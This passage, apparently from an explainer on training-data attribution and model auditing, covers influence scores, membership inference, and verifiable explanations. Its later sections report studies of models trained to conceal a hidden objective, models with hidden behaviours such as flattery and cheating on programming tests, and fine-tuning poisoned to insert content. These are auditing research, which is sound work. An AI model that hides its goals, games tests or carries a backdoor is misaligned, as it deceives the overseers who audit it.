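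For the last column, Zhang and colleagues used knowledge distillation, training each proxy to match the target's output probabilities as well as the correct labels. This brought the proxies' outputs closer to the target's but hardly changed the LDS. TRAK depends on gradients with respect to the parameters, and these gradients can differ even when two networks give similar outputs. Being able to query the model therefore adds little to this approach.

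The results were similar for text and music. With GPT-2 as the target, a proxy of the same design had an LDS of 0.17, compared with 0.16 for one with two-thirds as many parameters and 0.10 for one with 3% as many. For a six-layer music model, a proxy of the same design scored 0.46 and a three-layer proxy scored 0.45, but a nine-layer proxy scored only 0.29.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* gives more evidence that a well-designed small proxy can work. It reports that the LDS for a large ImageNet classifier fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies up to 1,000 times smaller. It also compared language models trained on ten different datasets. A proxy with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation than the 760-million-parameter target, responded to the choice of dataset in much the same way. This held on some tests even when the proxy's answers were no better than guesses.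 A proxy with 40 million parameters was less reliable on two sets of factual questions. The language-model comparisons concern whole datasets, so they don't show that a proxy would pick out the same individual texts.

#### What a proxy cannot reveal

All of these LDS figures are low, even when the proxy and the target have the same design. The LDS also tests predictions about a *type* of model, because the researchers retrain the target's design many times. Zhang and colleagues point out that this differs from explaining a particular trained model. Lee and colleagues' work with MAGIC showed that the difference can be large, since their scores for the same texts barely agreed between training runs.

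Zhang and colleagues also computed scores on untrained networks with random parameters, and the LDS was still above zero. For GPT-2, scores from the model before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.18, slightly higher than the 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned model. So part of the LDS comes from the data and the network's design, and an outsider can obtain that part without the model. This is useful for choosing training data before paying for a training run, but much less useful for finding out why a particular model gave a particular answer.

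#### Borrowed scores for language models

Nearly all current language models are transformers, so an outsider can usually guess the general design. She could also use an open-weight model instead of training a proxy. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested how well influence scores carry over from one model to another. They fine-tuned models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families on bad advice about cars, careers or education, which made the models also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then used gradient similarity to score each training example's influence on this behaviour.

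For the advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education it was sometimes negative. Scores from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so training randomness explains only a small part of the disagreement.

Paulo and colleagues also retrained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on filtered data. Fine-tuning on all the career advice made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the most influence, according to OLMo's own scores, lowered this to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. Scores from Qwen and Llama models generally produced a smaller gap between the two results. Using scores from a model in the same family was not clearly better, since the best scores for a Llama or Qwen model sometimes came from another family.

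Luo and colleagues had more success using scores from another model. They used a ranking from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to choose which training answers to rewrite for three other models. Depending on the model and the stage of training, the rewriting was either less or more effective than when it was based on the model's own ranking. Scores from another model can therefore help someone choose data to change, but they are weak evidence about which examples shaped a specific model.

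#### Matching text instead of estimating influence

Someone with the training data can also search it for the wording of an output, which requires neither gradients nor the model. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that does this for the fully open OLMo models:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data.
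2. It keeps the stretches with the longest and least common wording, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by keyword similarity to the prompt and the response.

The search is fast because its index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. If the whole phrase isn't there, an entry next to where it would appear matches as much of its beginning as any text in the data does. OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens, almost 30 times as many as Chang and colleagues searched with TrackStar, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a response of average length.

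In one example, OLMo solved a competition math problem, and the tool found a step of its calculation word for word in the training data. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the output. The model might have learned the step from hundreds of other documents, including some that phrase it differently. Chang and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because the passages found by keyword search stated the right fact more often but changed the model's answer less.

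Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Because each new name interrupts the match, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a method designed for this task on snippets longer than 15 tokens. The 100-point scale measures how highly each method ranked the true source.

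The matches may also be in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matching tokens in the reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision. A decision takes only a few words, which presumably accounts for part of the difference. Even so, the matches do little to explain why the model decided as it did.

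*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to image generators. It scores training images by comparing small patches of them with patches of the generated image, without using the generator. The method would therefore give identical scores for two generators that produced the same image from the same training data, even if they had learned to produce it in different ways.

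### When the data are missing

Zhang and colleagues' proxies all relied on the full training data. Without those data, the methods that remain answer different questions.

| Method | What the user needs | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring candidate texts | The weights, and texts of her own | Would giving this text more weight in training change the output? |
| Approximating the data | The weights before and after fine-tuning, and a large public collection of texts | Which available texts would train a similar model? |
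| Membership inference | Usually output probabilities, and the text in question | Did the developer train on this text? |

#### Scoring candidate texts

A publisher with an open-weight model could compute influence scores for its own books. It could also train the model a little more on one book and measure how the model's answers change. Wei and colleagues note that further training also works for data the model has never seen.

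Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse this procedure. Their method, DABGO, trains the model on its own output and measures how the loss on each candidate text changes. It makes two altered copies of the model, one from ten steps that make the output more likely and the other from ten steps that make it less likely. The score of a text z is

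|L(z, θ₋) − L(z, θ₊)|

where θ₋ and θ₊ are the parameters of the two copies.

Influence can be computed in the reverse direction because swapping the query and the training example doesn't change the product of their gradients and the inverse Hessian. DABGO replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix that has one number per parameter, based on squared gradients over the training data. An outsider without that data would have to estimate the matrix from other texts.

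The three-point model y = θx from earlier shows the symmetry. Its fitted value is θ = 2, and the query is (1, 0). A small step that lowers the query's loss takes θ to 1.9, and an equal step that raises it takes θ to 2.1.

| Point | Loss at θ = 1.9 | Loss at θ = 2.1 | Change | DABGO score | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(1, 1) | 0.405 | 0.605 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| B(1, 5) | 4.805 | 4.205 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1.00 |
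| C(2, 3) | 0.320 | 0.720 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The changes are in the same ratio as the influence scores, 1 : −3 : 2. DABGO then takes absolute values, so it ranks B first without showing that B's influence on the query is negative. A user who cares about the direction can keep the sign.

Once the two copies exist, scoring a text only requires running both of them on it, without computing a gradient for each text. But every new output needs its own pair of copies and two passes over all the candidate texts. Berdoz and colleagues consider this impractical for the largest models.

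Researchers tested DABGO on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on old books. For each output, they trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the output's probability changed in either direction. With ten Wikipedia passages, the average change was 78% for DABGO, 57% for keyword search and 9% for both TrackStar and random selection. This test probably favours DABGO, because DABGO also ranks texts by the size of a change regardless of direction. The researchers also ran TrackStar without its query-specific correction. A fairer test is to retrain the model from scratch without the top-ranked passages. For four outputs from the model trained on books, removing DABGO's top 20, 50 or 100 passages raised the loss on the output more than removing the other methods' choices did. Four outputs are too few to establish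 how reliable the method is.

#### Approximating the data from the weights

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, use a model's weights to approximate its missing fine-tuning data. Their method requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The difference, θ(after) − θ(before), shows how the fine-tuning data moved the parameters. The method then searches a public collection for texts that would together move the parameters in the same direction.

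The method has to choose the texts as a group. Suppose fine-tuning moved two parameters by (2, 2). Training on text U or text V would move them in the direction (3, 0), and training on text W in the direction (0, 2). If each text is scored separately by its dot product with (2, 2), U and V get 6 each and W gets 4, so a ranking picks U and V. Their total is (6, 0), which is 45° away from (2, 2). U and W add up to (3, 2), which is only about 11° away. The method therefore adds one text at a time, taking into account those already chosen. It also uses the fine-tuned model to label the texts, since their correct labels are unknown.

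In the main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 news articles to sort them into four topics. They then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which came from the real training data. A new model trained on the selected passages sorted news articles with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. On film reviews, the figures were 64%, 55% and 81%.

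The selected passages were good substitutes for the real data but did not closely resemble them. The distance in meaning between the selected collection and the real articles was 1.07, barely less than the 1.11 for random passages. In a separate check, replacing the selected texts with real ones lowered the distance to 0.685. When the team added real training texts to the pool, the results improved as the share of real texts grew, which suggests that the method can sometimes pick out the real data if they are public.

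Different datasets can lead to the same parameters, as the two versions of the three-point dataset did, so a good substitute doesn't have to contain the original examples. An outsider could compute influence scores for the substitute texts, but could not use them to identify which real examples mattered. The substitutes might be more useful for estimating the Hessian, which depends on the data as a whole, though Morris and colleagues did not test this. The method is also less suited to pretraining, which starts from random parameters that developers rarely publish.

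#### Membership inference

The simplest form of membership inference measures the model's loss on a text, because training on a text usually lowers its loss. The size of this drop is the text's influence on itself, which an influence function estimates by using the text as both training example and query. A single text among billions usually has very little influence on itself, and some texts have a low loss simply because they are easy to predict.

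Researchers often measure how well a method detects training texts by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some studies reported values of about 0.8 for large language models, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, explain why such results can mislead. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as the others. A simple classifier that counted words and never used the language model identified 94.7% of the training texts and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It could tell old articles from new ones, so a high score on this benchmark is not evidence that a method detects whether a text was used in training.

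Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from the Pythia models' published checkpoints and data order. Using a checkpoint from late in the first pass through the data, they compared texts the model had already been trained on with texts that came later in the shuffled order. Both groups came from the same source, so a method could tell them apart only by using the model. They tested six published methods on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Every AUC was between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

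A stronger method takes far more computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models for each attack, each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so that any given text was in the training data of some models but not others. If the loss on a text is usually about 2.2 for models trained on it and 2.6 for the rest, a loss of 2.1 from the target model suggests that the target was trained on it too.

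For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained with one pass through the data, as is common for large models, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. This is better than chance but too low to settle a dispute about a single text. The test was also easier than a real case, because the reference models drew on the same pool of texts as the target. An outsider rarely has such a pool, and training 128 models of commercial size would be far too expensive.

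Repetition makes training texts easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of its data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership inference works much better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data. A hospital that suspects a developer of fine-tuning a model on its records therefore has a better chance of detecting this than an author has of detecting an essay that may have appeared once in a pretraining corpus.

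For much ordinary text, it is unclear what counts as membership in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, and that a lightly edited copy may preserve private information without matching the original. For example, a developer might never collect a newspaper article but still train on dozens of web pages that quote most of it.

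## Can outsiders get these explanations without being handed the model or the data?

A developer can give an outsider a saliency map or a list of influential training examples without handing over its model or training data. The calculation runs on the developer's servers, so the outsider needs some reason to believe the result. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the outsider gets | What she still has to trust |
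|---|---|---|
| The developer computes the explanation | A finished map or ranking | The developer's choice of model, method and settings |
| An interface runs her requests | Gradients or scores for inputs she chooses | That the interface uses the same model as the public product |
| She works in a secured room | Full use of the model and data, but no copies | That the files are the real model and the complete training data |
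| The developer adds a cryptographic proof | An explanation, and a proof that the calculation was correct | That nobody trained the model to produce innocent-looking explanations |

### The developer computes the explanation

The company behind an X-ray classifier has both the model and the training images, so it could return a saliency map and the most influential training images with every probability.

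A developer may not want to release an honest explanation. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that denies someone a loan. The applicant could use the explanation in court to prove discrimination, so the bank has a reason to supply a harmless one. It could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or change the model after an audit.

Even when the bank uses the right model, it can choose settings that suit it, such as an Integrated Gradients baseline that ranks a harmless feature first. Someone with many decisions and explanations could check them against each other, but a single applicant sees only her own.

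### An interface for gradients and scores

An interface could provide the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 already worked this way, since customers could train the model but not download it. In a more flexible version, auditors write and debug their tests on a mock model and mock data that they can examine freely, and the developer then runs the tests on the real ones.

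An interface that returns input gradients is enough to produce a saliency map. An interface for influence functions could accept a query and a text, then return the text's influence score for that query. A publisher could then learn its own book's score and how it compares with those of the other training texts. Open weights alone would not reveal that comparison.

An outsider can partly check returned gradients against the public product. If the gradient implies that slightly brightening a patch raises the output by 0.02, she can brighten the patch and measure the change. A mismatch would expose gradients that were invented or came from a different model. Influence scores are much harder to check, because testing them directly requires retraining the model.

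The developer has to worry about what the interface reveals. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious risk, but that the products of weights and their input activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. They recommend a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and for someone to settle the dispute.

### A secured room

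Auditors can also work at the developer's premises, where they can use the files fully but can't take them away. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors also see confidential records, under contracts and laws that punish leaks and conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors may be less of a risk than a developer's own employees, whom rivals regularly try to hire. They are less sure that AI companies could enforce rules against leaks and conflicts of interest without a law behind them.

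Access in a secured room suits influence functions particularly well. The calculation may need several passes over the training data, and the auditor has to read the top-ranked examples to interpret them. In the room, she can read private records without publishing them.

An outsider who is given the model can check whether it matches the public product by sending both the same inputs. She has no equally simple way to check that the training data are complete. If the developer has removed an embarrassing collection of texts, influence functions will still rank the remaining texts, and the ranking won't show that anything is missing.

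A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can be used much like the room. It runs agreed code on encrypted files and signs a record of what it ran. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and whoever confirmed that the files were the right ones.

### Proving that an explanation is correct

ExpProof uses cryptography to address the bank's opportunities to cheat. It works with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of an input:

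1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank cannot later claim that it stands for different weights.
2. The applicant submits her details and a random number.
3. The bank returns its decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank calculated the explanation correctly from the committed weights, without revealing them.
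4. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

The random number stops the bank from picking altered copies that give a convenient explanation. The software combines this number with another random number that the bank committed to in advance, and uses the result to determine the copies.

Some steps are easier to check than to repeat. For example, the proof for LIME's fitted model includes a lower bound on the best possible error. If the model's error is close to that bound, its fit must be close to the best one, so there is no need to repeat the search.

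| | Standard LIME | LIME at the nearest point with a different decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

These figures are for one version of each method. Across all versions of standard LIME, making a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes. That would be quick enough for a loan decision, but the neural networks were small, with only two layers of 16 units and fewer than 700 parameters. Yadav and colleagues ran the tests on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, and used 300 altered copies per explanation. Rounding the weights so the proof could use them also reduced accuracy by about 1%.

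A proof for an influence function would need to cover much more. The developer would have to commit to the training data as well as the weights, then prove that it computed the gradients and the Hessian estimate correctly.

The proof shows only that the bank ran LIME correctly, so a verified explanation can still be misleading if LIME is misleading for that input. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could also train the model to make biased decisions whose explanations look innocent. Preventing this would require a further proof of how the bank trained the model.

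### Networks that hide what they use

Gradient maps are open to the same kind of manipulation. In 2019, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image can produce almost any chosen saliency map while the network's output stays nearly the same. In 2020, Christopher Anders and colleagues showed that the network itself can be changed so that it produces very different maps but behaves the same on real data.

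A lending example shows how this is possible. Suppose that a lender scores applicants by age alone, with lower scores for older people:

f = −age

The application form also asks for the age at which the applicant started work and the number of years she has worked since. Suppose that these two numbers always add up to her age. The lender can then add a term that is zero for every real applicant:

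g = −age + (age − starting age − years worked) = −starting age − years worked

| Network | Gradient for age | Gradient for starting age | Gradient for years worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both networks give every applicant the same score, but the map for g assigns age a value of zero. Changing the recorded age alone doesn't expose g either, because its output stays the same. A tester has to make changes that could occur in reality. If she raises age and years worked by ten each, both networks' scores fall by ten.

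Anders and colleagues proposed a defence along these lines, which keeps only the part of the gradient in directions where real data vary. In this example, both networks get the map (−0.67, −0.33, −0.33), with age ranked first. These directions are much harder to find for photographs or X-rays, and estimating them requires a collection of realistic images.

None of the four arrangements prevents this kind of manipulation. An interface would return the true gradients of g, and a cryptographic proof would certify them as correct. The auditor in the secured room is better placed to detect it, because she has realistic data to test with and may find records of how the lender trained the network.

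### What explanations give away

An accurate explanation can reveal information the developer has good reason to keep private. *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, by Shokri, Strobel and Zick, examines whether such explanations can expose the people in the training data.

#### Training data

Their smallest example is a network with one parameter θ, trained on two points, x = −1 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1. Its output is 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). Training keeps increasing θ, which flattens the output around the two training points. The table compares the gradient with respect to the input at one training point and at a new point.

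| Passes through the data | Gradient at x = 1 (training point) | Gradient at x = 0.5 (new point) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.215 | 0.383 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.386 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.206 |

After 1,000 passes, the gradient at the new point is about 30 times as large as at the training point, which suggests that a small gradient is a sign that a point was in the training data. But the difference depends partly on which new point is chosen. At x = 2, another new point, the gradient after 100 passes is only about 0.0005, far smaller than at the training point, so a small gradient may just mean that the network is confident.

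Shokri and colleagues also trained larger networks on artificial data with 200 features. Gradients tended to be larger for new points than for training points, and the difference grew as more of the features carried information about the label. They report that an attacker who sees only the predicted label and a gradient-based explanation can identify training points about as well as one who sees all the output probabilities.

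The networks in the artificial-data tests had memorised their 500 training points. They classified all of these correctly, but their accuracy on new points was between 56% and 88%. The gradients of a large language model trained on each text only once should reveal much less, since membership inference works poorly on such models. A hospital's classifier, trained with many passes over data from a small set of patients, is more worrying.

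Influential examples leak data more directly, because the explanation consists of training data. Shokri and colleagues found that an attacker could choose queries to explore the training set and recover significant parts of it. Unusual people were most at risk. Koh and Liang's hospital model shows why, since four children dominated the influence scores for one misclassified child. Returning those children's records would have explained the error very well, but it would also have breached their privacy.

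A developer could return only the scores, or only the scores of texts the user already has. Either choice protects the other records but makes the explanation much less useful. A doctor who sees a score of 0.3 for "training image 41,206" cannot tell whether that image contains the same marker as her patient's X-ray.

#### The model

Gradients with respect to the input can also reveal a network's weights. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so one gradient is enough to recover them. Recovering them from outputs takes about one query per input feature.

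A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs takes a little more work. Consider

f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 3) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂ − 9)

An outsider can hold x₂ at 1 and raise x₁ from 0. The gradient starts at (0, 0), jumps to (2, 1) when x₁ passes 1, and to (3, 5) when x₁ passes 5. The changes in the gradient, (2, 1) and then (1, 4), give the weights of the first and second units. The points where the jumps occur determine the constants 3 and 9.

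Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in 2019 that a search using gradients can recover a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, and that the number of queries it uses doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has. In their experiments, rebuilding a model from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than from predictions. The proof doesn't cover networks with many layers, so it is weak evidence that anyone could copy a large language model this way.

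A developer can reduce the risk by limiting the number of queries or by returning coarser maps, such as Grad-CAM's, though these also give an honest user less information.

### How much has deeper access helped?

Several teams have tested what auditors can find with different levels of access. None of these tests used saliency maps or influence functions, so they provide evidence about the value of the access the two methods need, not about the methods themselves.

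#### A model with a hidden objective

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of its Claude model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, taught the model about them, and then trained it to conceal its objective. Four teams tried to find the objective. The three that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model through an API, failed.

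In one technique that VentureBeat describes, researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model had been trained to conceal its objective only in its own answers, so the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the objective. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret.

The result supports deeper access, but it comes from one model, and only one team lacked that access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. They had the access needed to compute influence functions, at least for a sample of the training data, but the result doesn't show that doing so would have helped.

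In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. In the original exercise, 1.2% of the invented user messages had revealed something about the biases, and a related technique, asking the model to complete a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, had worked 11.4% of the time. Both techniques almost always failed on the new model. A feature from a sparse autoencoder became active when the model acted on the biases, but the researchers don't know whether an auditor would have worked out the objective from it. They released the model with its training data, so anyone with enough computing power could try influence functions on it.

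#### Larger comparisons

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor and could make ten guesses at the behaviour. The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

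| Tools given to the auditor, besides ordinary chat | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many text openings for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Many generated user messages | 53.2% |
| Many answers with a prescribed beginning | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. In each, another model wrote varied prompts and returned all the results to the auditor. Tools that did use internals helped with only some models. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker of two kinds of training in concealment. They lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for models that received the stronger kind.

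The auditor's poor use of the evidence was part of the problem. In one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might get more from the same tools. The best tools also require more control than many commercial products allow, such as the ability to set how an answer begins.

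Two studies of medical models found even less benefit from the weights. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks on simulated patients with a known relationship hidden in the data. They then tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find the relationship using a calculation tool that contained either the weights or only a way to query the network. The model succeeded in all 39 runs, with networks of up to 38,401 weights, and did as well with queries as with weights. When it had to read the weights without a tool, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

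The second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used real data from a stroke trial. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a group of patients whose risk was set too low. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using queries alone. It also wrote a simpler model to imitate each model. For two neural networks without planted flaws, the imitation explained 95.1% of the variation in the output when GPT-6 Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it did not.

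Its other findings were less reliable. Of 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of these were real but small effects, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that the researchers could not find in the model. These models had only 25 inputs, and the instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for. An X-ray has far too many pixels to explore so thoroughly, and an investigator would not be told in advance which shortcut to look for.

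Queries can sometimes locate a problem in training data that the auditor has never seen. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied language models that an attacker had poisoned during fine-tuning so that they inserted chosen content when doing one particular task. The method compares the fine-tuned model with the original on 141 candidate tasks and picks the three on which their next-word probabilities differ most. It then looks for phrases that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's. Attention activations and other internal states were no better than these probabilities at locating the task. The method gives an outsider part of what an influence function would, but it identifies a kind of training data rather than individual examples. It also requires access to the original model, and the poisoned task has to be among the candidates.

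The results suggest queries work well when the fault changes the output for inputs the auditor is likely to try. Deeper access matters more when the model's outputs hide the fault or only rare inputs trigger it.

### How much access should an audit include?

Casper and colleagues argue that deeper access can give auditors better evidence that a fault is absent. A query can show that a fault exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can rule one out. Their example is a language model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can collect conversations in which this doesn't happen. With access to the activations, she can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on politics. If it succeeds, this doesn't show that they do, because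 a model can encode a user's politics without this affecting its answers.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because the training data or training procedure alone shows only what a system might do. The same data can produce models that behave quite differently, depending on the design and settings, and so can the same procedure. Querying the model shows how it actually behaves. This argument counts against auditing the data alone, but not against influence functions, which use the data together with the trained model.

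Black-box results can differ from a system's behaviour in practice, although Cen and Alur claim that a match is guaranteed. A system can treat test inputs differently from real ones, as in the attack on LIME and SHAP, and a developer can connect the auditor to a different version. Gradients from an interface have the same weakness, which is one reason to compare the model under audit with the public product.

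Cen and Alur propose deciding how much further access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a statistical test. The auditor states a starting presumption, chooses how often she is willing to be wrong, and works out what evidence could overturn the presumption. They compare this to the burden of proof in law. If an X-ray classifier is presumed to ignore markers, a critic has to find evidence that it relies on them, perhaps with queries alone. Under the opposite presumption, the developer has to supply evidence that the classifier ignores them, and has more reason to open its model and data to an auditor.

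The access an auditor needs also depends on the law the audit serves. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring software, which compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and outputs are enough for that comparison. In some places, including the European Union, a person harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation. The US standards agency NIST holds that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors can reliably meet that standard with queries alone, so a regulator who adopts it has a reason to ask for an interface to the gradients or a place in a secured room.
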